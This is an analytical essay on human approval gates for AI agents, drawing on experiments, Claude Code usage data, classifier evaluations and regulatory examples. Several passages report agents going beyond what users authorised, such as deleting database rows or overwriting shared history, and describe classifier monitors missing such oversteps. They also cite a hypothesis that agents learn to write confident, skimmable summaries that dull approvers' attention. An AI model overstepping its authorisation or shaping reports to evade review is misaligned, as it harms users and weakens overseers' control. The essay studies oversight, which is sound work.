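Both regimes depend on a point that every transaction has to pass through. A card payment can't reach the merchant without the payment companies, and an order can't reach the exchange without a broker. The refund agent's payments similarly go through a company such as Stripe. A regulator could require payment companies to block agent refunds above a limit, and the companies could enforce that limit without knowing anything about the model.

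Refusals, such as those over the kettle and the wreath, don't pass through any such point, and neither does a rejected job applicant's file, which stays in the employer's software. A broker can stop a bad order by blocking it, but blocking a refusal would still leave the shopper without her money. The shop would have to pay automatically when nobody reviews the case, or promise an answer within a set time.

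Errors are also hard to measure. Payment companies learn about much of their fraud from cardholders who check their statements and complain. But a shopper who receives $340 by mistake has no reason to report it, and a shopper whom the agent wrongly refuses may assume the refusal was correct. If a law let shops raise their limits when their recorded error rate fell, a shop could most easily get a higher limit by no longer looking for errors.

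Audits of random samples would help, but they take many cases. The loosest of the card rates is 0.13%, and to be reasonably confident that the share of wrong refunds is below that, an auditor would need to check about 2,300 refunds and find no mistakes. At $4 each, the checks would cost around $9,200. A shop with 10,000 refunds a month could manage this, but one with 50 a month would need almost four years to collect the cases, and by then it would probably have changed models several times. The imaginary agent's 2% error rate is about 15 times the card limit, so it would not be exempt under rules like these.

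Under strong authentication, payers confirm payments of their own money and usually know whether they meant to buy something, whereas an approver at the shop is judging a stranger's claim with somebody else's money at stake. Copying the payment rules would give agents a well-designed schedule for when to ask for approval, but it would not improve the answers.

The broker rule seems easier to copy. A law could require every business whose agent moves money to set a per-payment limit and a daily limit, keep both outside the agent's control, and have a named manager certify each year that they work. The shop would still choose $200 or $262. A shop that entered $1 million would have to defend that figure as appropriate, just as a broker must. Much of this wouldn't need a human approver, since a daily cap can stop an agent even when nobody is awake.

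The SEC and the EU can also rely on licences. They know which firms are brokers and payment companies, they inspect them, and a firm that loses its licence has to stop trading. Businesses don't need a licence to run a refund agent, and in most places no official has a list of those that run one. MAS comes closest to having such a list, because it already supervises every bank and insurer covered by its guidelines.

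Monetary limits suit decisions where the potential loss is financial. The woman in Vienna lost a €10 phone contract, and no monetary limit would have sent her case to a human reviewer. For decisions like hers, lawmakers have to specify the type of decision that needs review, as in Article 22 and the California rules, and then find a way to check whether the reviewer actually reviewed it.

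## Experiments on whether approvers catch errors

An approver can open every request, have full authority to refuse it, and still approve wrong ones. To measure how often that happens, researchers plant an error and count how many people reject it. The earlier calculations assumed that the shop's approver catches 80% of wrong refunds. In the experiments below that measured something close to a detection rate, the rate ranged from about 5% to about 46%, depending on who was checking and for how long.

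### A dangerous command in a coding session

The most direct test of an agent's approval gate is the one Anthropic cited when it changed Claude Code's default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing harmful could run whatever the tester clicked. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

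Only 143 of them refused the command, or 13.6%. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
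| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised blocked commands from 937 to 943. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers should have caught about 16 of those if their misses were independent of the classifier's. They caught six, so the testers and the classifier probably tend to miss the same commands. A business that estimates the safety of a double check by multiplying the two miss rates will overestimate it.

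Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the planted command's position, and people who click quickly may reach 50 prompts more often. Even the early figure is below the 20% floor that Turan assumed for a tired reviewer.

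Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. But people usually try harder when they know they are taking part in an evaluation, and the command was meant to be obvious.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 13.6% could mean that everybody catches about one in seven, or that a careful minority catches nearly all of them and the rest catch none. The difference matters to a company that employs only one approver.

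The largest gap is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier and the testers blocked safe commands. A classifier or tester that blocked every command would score 100% on this test. In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of prompts. If the testers rejected safe commands at that rate, they could distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones to some extent, but not well.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) avoids this problem by simulating an agent that sometimes goes beyond what the user asked for, and counting both the required actions completed and the oversteps blocked. It compares approval of each action, automated review, and standing rules that participants write before a simulated working day. The paper also cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some oversteps when prompts were deliberately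 ambiguous, so 89% on clearly dangerous commands may not carry over to less clear ones.

Developers can also stop an agent by interrupting it, without waiting for an approval prompt. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, approval requests get less scrutiny from developers who watch the agent's output and interrupt when needed. Some of the people who click through prompts may be relying on their ability to interrupt instead.

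### Professionals who followed fair and biased advice equally

Anthropic's testers approved too much, but the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, found a different problem among people who overrode the AI freely. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, which involved 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

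First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. Each applicant added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, and also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to return. The professionals then made twelve choices, each between two applicants. They earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, or if the person they lent to had returned more money.

One group of professionals chose without AI. A second group saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told the second and third groups which AI they had, and warned the third that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

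The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

The biased grades still affected decisions. Professionals who chose alone favoured women. Those using the fair AI showed no such preference, and those using the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe algorithm aversion (a reluctance to take a machine's advice) rather than automation bias, but the overseers didn't correct the discrimination.

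This is a reason not to judge the quality of review by the rejection rate. Suppose the shop's approver refused 45% of refunds at random. She would catch about 45% of the wrong ones, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers, but she would also refuse about 4,400 of the month's 9,800 correct refunds.

Choosing between two people is a different task from accepting or rejecting one proposal, so the 55% isn't a detection rate. The follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals may be more useful to a business designing an approval gate. The interviewees put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well, both of which an employer can fix.

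Other people have followed biased advice much more readily. *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, an article in the trade publication HRD, describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five had equal credentials, and the simulated AI's suggestions were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Participants' choices mirrored the bias. They may have seen little reason to disagree with the AI because nothing else separated the equally qualified candidates.

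### Whether a better AI makes people check less

If approvers check less as the agent improves, some of the improvement will be lost. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), before today's agents existed. He hired 181 professional recruiters for an hour each and had them decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, judging only mathematical ability. The applications came from real people who had taken an international skills test, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters earned up to $20 extra for accuracy.

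He randomly assigned the recruiters to an AI that was almost always right, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. He told those with an AI how accurate it was and let them practise with it. The figures in the table are his estimated effects added to the average for recruiters without AI.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
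| Followed the AI | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application. They made the correct decision only one percentage point more often than recruiters with the 85% AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference is clearer on a ten-point scale that also counts the recruiter's confidence, but even there it is borderline.

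Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, as quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins 2024), says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. But in Dell'Acqua's estimates they did slightly better, by a margin too small to be sure of. They also spent about as long on each application as recruiters working alone. The experiment is stronger evidence that people look harder when an AI is visibly fallible than that they stop looking when it is good.

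In the same table, recruiters who used the 85% accurate AI made correct decisions 74% of the time, so the employer would have got more accurate decisions from the AI alone.

Dell'Acqua explains the drop in effort with a simple model. In it, being right is worth 1 to the recruiter, and the effort of checking carefully subtracts *C*. She checks only when, given the AI's advice, the chance that the candidate is suitable lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.05, she checks when that chance is between 5% and 95%. A more accurate AI puts more candidates outside this range, so she checks fewer, and in the model this can make their combined decisions worse.

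If the shop's approver has the same *C* and the agent is wrong 2% of the time, the model predicts that she never checks an ordinary refund. Checking takes more effort than she expects it to be worth, so she isn't being careless. The shop could change her choice by paying her for errors she catches or by making checks easier. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might help, but he didn't test them.

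### How much wrong advice lowers accuracy

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. Healthcare was the most common setting, with 11 of the studies. Researchers usually measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with wrong advice.

Incorrect automated advice can sharply reduce doctors' accuracy. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists AI suggestions on mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Bond and colleagues (2018) tested 30 doctors reading heart traces. Incorrect automated diagnoses cut accuracy from 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows and from 86% to 27% among the other doctors.

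Experience made a difference of about 26 percentage points in the first experiment and 14 in the second, likely more than most changes to a screen would make. Even so, the specialists were wrong more than half the time when the machine was wrong. Another study in the review, by Gaube and colleagues (2021), found that radiologists rated AI advice as lower in quality but relied on it anyway, so asking approvers whether they trust the agent may reveal little about whether they rely on it.

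Three studies in the review found no automation bias, or general tendency to defer to machines. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's (2023) experiment on employment decisions, participants followed the algorithm selectively. They were more inclined to end a teacher's contract on a low score if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name rather than a Dutch-sounding one. The other two studies suggested that people accept advice that matches what they already believe.

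### What has made people check

Giving approvers explanations of the AI's decisions has had poor results in experiments. Heatmaps that highlighted suspicious areas on mammograms improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong. Romeo and Conti also describe experiments in which complex explanations added to people's mental load, very simple ones made them more vulnerable to bad advice, and offering several formats didn't help them spot errors. An explanation for a refund can be just as persuasive when the refund is wrong. The photograph of the torn lining is more useful because the approver can check the agent's claim against it.

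Making people think before they see the AI's answer has worked better. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways: showing the AI's advice only on request, making people wait for it, and having them decide first and then revise. When the AI was wrong, people relied on it significantly less with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they liked the designs less because they took more effort. Agudo and colleagues (2024) likewise found that people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming a judgement were more likely to accept a wrong one.

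The shop could copy this by showing the approver the complaint, the photograph and the policy, asking for a decision, and only then revealing what the agent proposed. This would slow each review, which might be worth it for 20 refunds a day, but a developer who gets a prompt every minute would probably switch it off.

The evidence is mixed on whether emphasising accountability helps. A review of 74 studies, summarised on the blog Ethical Psychology (2026), lists training and emphasising users' accountability among the things that reduce automation bias. But in an experiment on hiring dashboards that Romeo and Conti include, stressing people's responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly they checked the AI's recommendations. Telling them that the AI could make mistakes did increase checking, and more thorough checking improved accuracy. A line on the approval screen such as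 "this agent misread 1 in 50 purchase dates last month" may therefore help more than "you are responsible for this decision".

Giving people more time also helps. Cao and colleagues (2023) found that people followed the AI's suggestion more closely when they had less time for the final decision, and trusted their own judgement more when they had longer to look at the case beforehand. The effect was weaker in tasks that required more reasoning.

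Higher stakes don't reliably make people more sceptical. Sato and colleagues (2020) gave participants an alert system that was right 70% of the time. Those in the high-risk condition trusted it more, particularly when they were busy, although they still monitored it. A shop therefore can't assume that approvers will check a $3,400 refund more closely than a smaller one.

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is the most relevant figure on the number of requests, although it is unclear who reached the later prompts. It suggests that an organization should try giving approvers fewer requests before it tries improving the approval screen.

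### Whether agents weaken the people who oversee them

These experiments all cover short periods. Over months, approvers might improve with practice or lose the skills they need. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that approvers get worse, partly because of how companies design agents.

Their argument starts with workload. Someone using an agent has to do their own work while authorising the agent's actions and anticipating what might go wrong. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them. People respond with shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do.

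The longer-term part of the argument draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails. An employee who has judged returns by hand for years knows what ordinary wear looks like, but someone hired to approve the agent's proposals may never learn this.

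Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired user's careless approval counts as a success. The agent could then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make later approvals even less careful.

The first part fits the experiments well. The claim about lost skills has less support, since much of the evidence the paper cites comes from other kinds of automation, self-reports, or tasks such as writing essays with a chatbot. The paper presents the feedback loop as a hypothesis. Testing either one would require following approvers for months and planting errors throughout.

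The first of three alternative views the paper answers is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise over many steps, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Their reply shows that the task is harder, but not that practice won't help. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine give better support for doubting that people will adapt. They found that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The same article also mentions examples of successful oversight, such as British child welfare experts who corrected bad algorithmic advice.

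The second view is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. According to the paper, this is partly right, but explanations require the same attention that approvers are running out of, and a better interface can't fix a shift that is too long or an approver who doesn't know the subject. The experiments on explanations support these objections.

The third is that better alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on the preferences of inattentive people could reward agents for behavior that keeps those people inattentive.

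A separate automated check is a more achievable alternative to human approval than a perfectly aligned agent. The paper accepts such checks as a supplement to human review, for properties that need no judgement. On Anthropic's figures, the human contribution to catching clearly dangerous commands was six in 1,053, which makes it hard to justify interrupting a developer for that purpose. Anthropic's study doesn't cover questions that need judgement, such as whether a torn lining is a manufacturing fault or the shopper's doing.

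The paper's remedies include regular breaks, rotating people between tasks, having them do some of the work without AI, and assigning approval to people who don't benefit when the agent's output goes through. An employer could also track whether review times are shrinking while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behavior to satisfy the measure. An approver who knows her reviews are timed can leave each request open for a minute without reading it.

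### From an experiment to the shop's own threshold

A randomized experiment can show that one gate catches more errors than another, or that an assumption is unsafe. Anthropic's experiment, for example, shows that it is unsafe to assume 80%. But an experiment can't determine the shop's dollar limit, which also depends on the shop's own error rate and costs. Even the detection rate doesn't transfer to the shop. The rates of 46% for the most experienced radiologists and 5% for testers deep into a coding session come from people looking for different errors in different conditions, and neither group was judging refunds.

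Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI rules, recommends using human monitors only in cases where they have been proven to prevent harm. The shop can try to prove this by planting errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. Suppose it adds one false claim a day to the approver's queue, with a safeguard to prevent payment, and she catches 40 of the first 50. Her detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%, which puts the threshold between about $235 and $315.

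The test may make her more alert. At 15 reviews a day and a 2% error rate, she normally sees a wrong refund request about once every three working days. One planted claim a day raises the share of wrong requests in her queue from 2% to 8%, and she may start looking for them. One planted claim a week would affect her alertness less, but collecting 50 would take almost a year.

The shop should also plant some genuine claims that look suspicious, such as a shopper returning two identical coats in the same week because both had torn linings. Otherwise, an approver who refused every claim would get a perfect score.

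## Usage data, audits and surveys of deployed systems

The log of a working agent shows that a person clicked "approve", but seldom whether they should have, because ordinary requests don't come with a right answer as the false claims planted in a shop approver's queue do. The advantage of logs over experiments is that they cover people doing their own work with their own files at stake. Anthropic has published such data for Claude Code and for the agents that businesses build on its models.

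### Approval rates in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. If it counted the same way both times, the share of prompts that users rejected fell from 7% to 3% in five months. Anthropic doesn't give a sample or a period for either figure.

Anthropic blames habit for much of this, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful person would approve too. The approval rate alone can't separate the two explanations. Suppose four approvers at the shop each review 10,000 refunds, of which 200 are wrong, and the first three also refuse 2% of the correct ones.

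| Approver | Share approved | Wrong refunds paid |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every wrong refund | 96.0% | 0 |
| Catches 80% | 96.4% | 40 |
| Catches 13.6% | 97.8% | 173 |
| Refuses 3% at random, without reading | 97.0% | 194 |

The best and worst approvers differ by one percentage point, and the approver with the highest approval rate isn't the worst. The shop would learn more by planting errors like the one in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers.

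The rise from 93% to 97% also has innocent explanations. A better model, for example, proposes fewer bad commands, so users have less to reject. But users who write rules to let routine commands through should be left with less routine ones, which they might reject more often.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. This is the best evidence in the data that people read what they approve, at least when there is something to discuss. But many of those rejections probably mean "do it another way", so 39% isn't the rate at which users catch errors.

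Approving a plan also can't replace approving the action. Zhu and Cai point out that someone who sees only a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details. The shop's approver might sensibly agree to "refund the shopper for the torn coat" and never see that the agent then entered $3,400 instead of $340.

### Users who set their own thresholds

The approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

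Many of the rules are very broad. About 5% of users have a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43% have one that allows anything run through an interpreter such as Python. The second kind is almost as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete files or call a payment system. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave Claude almost unlimited permission, and in the second, about half did.

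A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Those sessions produce no prompts, so they don't count towards the 97%. At some point, 62% of users had either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

The individual user, who knows least about a company's total exposure, often sets the threshold in practice. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were making its engineers more likely to turn the checks off. Since mid-May, the automated check has blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions.

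Developers report similar habits when surveyed. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, 30.8% of respondents said they review changes step by step. More said they check the result once the agent has finished (52.3%) or set limits before it starts (50.5%), and some evidently do more than one of these. About a quarter said their attention was limited or had declined over time. People may underreport this because it means admitting to careless work.

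### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of their sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

The increase may not show people changing their minds. The comparison covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted fewer approval prompts from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the increase could come from people finding the setting to change this.

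Experienced users interrupted Claude more often, though, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

The reasons for the interruptions only partly support this. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Preventing harm isn't among the common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented it.

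Interrupting also requires someone to be watching at the right moment. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a mistake. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. The settings an administrator sees don't include this part of the approval threshold. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

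Anthropic uses these findings to argue against laws that would require a person to approve every action. It says such laws would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The argument is stronger for programming than for refunds. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it and compare versions before release.

### Harm in real sessions

A business mainly wants to know whether human oversight reduces harm, which approval rates and interruptions don't measure. Anthropic studied this in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, starting with those its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity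 score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These figures describe only flagged sessions, so they don't show that auto mode causes less harm. Suppose the safety systems flag 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then appear in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, making auto mode look slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't give the real flagging rates. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

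Even without the comparison, the 6.3% shows that serious harm nobody had clearly asked for still occurred in sessions with manual approval.

The March account of auto mode reports how often the classifier blocks safe actions, a figure missing from the tester study. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, an early version blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It reached that rate in two stages. A quick first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and a slower second check cleared most of those.

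The second check also let more of the dangerous actions through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user authorised, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The sample isn't suitable for comparing the classifier with people, because it includes actions that employees had refused.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who asks Claude to "clean up" a set of code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. An approver at the shop could make the same mistake by approving whatever amount the agent proposes because the shopper's complaint is valid.

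Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched the checks off and "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action. A company can't tell from a 97% approval rate which group its employees belong to.

### What a platform can see of its customers' agents

Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the company can follow a session from beginning to end. It sees much less of the agents that customers build on its API, the interface through which their software calls the model. For the February study, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from this API traffic. Each call is a single action, such as looking up a record or sending an email, and Claude judged it from the surrounding text.

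About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible.

The human involvement figure is probably too high as a description of that text. Anthropic checked Claude's judgements and found that Claude was nearly always right when it found no person involved, but sometimes saw one who wasn't there. For example, an agent that screens shoppers' messages for abuse handles text that people wrote, although nobody is directing the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. It also treats the 80% as an upper bound on direct human oversight.

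Anthropic cannot see reviews that take place in the customer's own software, so the true figure could also be higher. The 73% is therefore an upper limit on the human involvement visible in the requests, and the share of actions that someone reviews could be lower or higher.

"Involved" is also weaker than "approved". A support employee who types "refund this coat" is involved in the refund, even if nobody looks at the amount.

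Anthropic sampled individual calls, so the percentages don't describe businesses either. A coding agent that edits 300 files counts 300 times, while a refund agent that makes four calls counts four times. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent.

The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. Anthropic gives the three shares separately, so they don't show whether anyone approved those actions. All of them could fall within the 27% of calls with no visible person. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes less practical as tasks involve more steps.

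Claude also rated each call for risk on a scale of 1 to 10. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and calls that traded cryptocurrency autonomously averaged 2.2. Anthropic treats the scores as rough comparisons and can't tell whether the trades were real. Even if the trades were real, a platform that sees one call at a time may not know whether $5,000 is a trivial amount for the customer or all its savings. The platform couldn't set a sensible dollar limit from this data or reliably tell whether the customer had set one.

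### Three older systems

Outsiders have checked what happened with several older systems that left an important setting or judgement to the customer.

Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, supplied a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each hospital chose the score at which its staff would get an alert. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, using a cut-off of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays, correctly in about one case in eight, and missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis.

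A different cut-off wouldn't have solved the problem. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model gave the first a higher score only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Lowering the cut-off would catch more cases, but it would also give staff far too many false alarms. Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. If so, Epic was relying on each hospital to do work that many may not have had the staff or data for. In 2022 Epic released a revised model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it.

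Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition, gives each possible match a confidence score. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through it at the default threshold of 80%, and the service wrongly matched 28 of them to arrest photographs. Amazon replied that it recommended 99% for police work. But nothing in the product enforced that threshold, and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, told the news site Gizmodo in 2019 that it didn't use a threshold at all. Amazon had evidently been able to restrict police use without requiring the recommended threshold, since it suspended their use of the service in 2020 and extended the suspension indefinitely a year later.

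The Guardian reported in December 2025 that British police leaders had raised the match threshold for face searches of the national police database, after tests showed that the software produced more false matches for women and Black people. They had reversed the decision a month later because forces complained about losing leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, though that drop doesn't show how many of the lost leads were any good. Losing leads affected the forces directly, while false matches mainly harmed the people wrongly identified.

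In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that requires employers using certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to override other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet these criteria. An employer whose recruiters confirm nearly every score could say that a person makes the decision and that the law therefore doesn't apply.

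For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law and how many had decided it didn't cover them.

The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Relying on complaints works badly here because a rejected candidate may never learn that the employer used a tool.

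### What oversight costs

A business that expects no inspection has a financial reason to cut back on human review. According to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of an agent that does a customer-service task at a bank. Tokens, the units of text that model companies charge for, make up 20 to 25%. McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on adopting AI, attributes these estimates to its own analysis and client work but does not say how many banks or agents they cover.

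The percentage can mislead because it also depends on token prices. If those prices halved, oversight's share would rise to about 82% even if people reviewed no more cases. The figure also excludes fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent.

McKinsey's other numbers allow a rough estimate of what one review costs. In its example, an agent that helps a bank sign up new customers costs $10,000 to $15,000 a year for 2,500 customers and $15,000 to $20,000 for 5,000, so each extra customer costs about $2. McKinsey expects risk and other experts to review 10 to 20% of cases in this kind of work. If oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of the $2, a review costs between about $7 and $15. This estimate could be far from the true cost because it combines figures from two kinds of banking work and assumes that the yearly totals include oversight.

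If a review at the shop cost $7 to $15 instead of $4, the threshold would rise from $262 to somewhere between $450 and $950. More wrong refunds would go out without review, but the higher threshold would still make financial sense for the shop.

Agents with nearly the same accuracy can also have very different human review costs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a result from *READY or Not* in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. For a shop with 10,000 refunds a month, that gap would mean 960 more reviews, costing $3,840.

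McKinsey advises businesses to redesign work so that fewer cases need a person and each review is simpler. A business could do this with a better approval screen or by raising the limit until the queue is short. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, repeats McKinsey's cost figure in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. He argues that banks need evidence of where human intervention catches real problems and where it only adds delay. He also thinks a checkpoint may be worth keeping for accountability even if the reviewer rarely changes anything.

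### What companies say about their own controls

Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) found that 21% of companies reported having a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Deloitte, which sells advice on AI, surveyed 3,235 people in 24 countries, from directors to chief executives, in August and September 2025. Half worked in IT and half in other parts of the business, according to *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, Deloitte's web page about the research.

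Deloitte prints the survey question under its charts but gives none for the 21% figure, so "mature" could mean anything from a tested system of limits to a committee with a policy document. The respondents were also describing their own companies. At the time, 77% of the companies used agents minimally or not at all, and many of those had little to govern yet, so the share might be higher among companies that rely on agents.

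For *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), McKinsey surveyed people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026, and scored their answers on four levels of maturity. Only about 30% of organisations reached level three or higher for control of agents. Organisations that had made someone clearly responsible for AI averaged 2.6 across all areas, compared with 1.8 for those that had not.

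About 8% of the organisations reported an AI-related incident. The true share may be higher, because organisations with weak controls are less likely to notice incidents.

Another McKinsey survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to covering thresholds. It collected answers from 1,719 people in May and June, and its list of practices included having determined "how and when model outputs need a human in the loop". This was among the practices more common at companies that attributed at least 5% of their operating profit to AI and described AI's value as significant. *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*, an article in the trade publication PPC Land, reported the same pattern in the previous year's survey.

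The successful group had only 92 respondents, and the direction of causation isn't clear. Good rules for review might make AI more profitable, or companies that make money from AI might have more time to write rules. A company could also truthfully tick the box after deciding that "a manager checks anything important".

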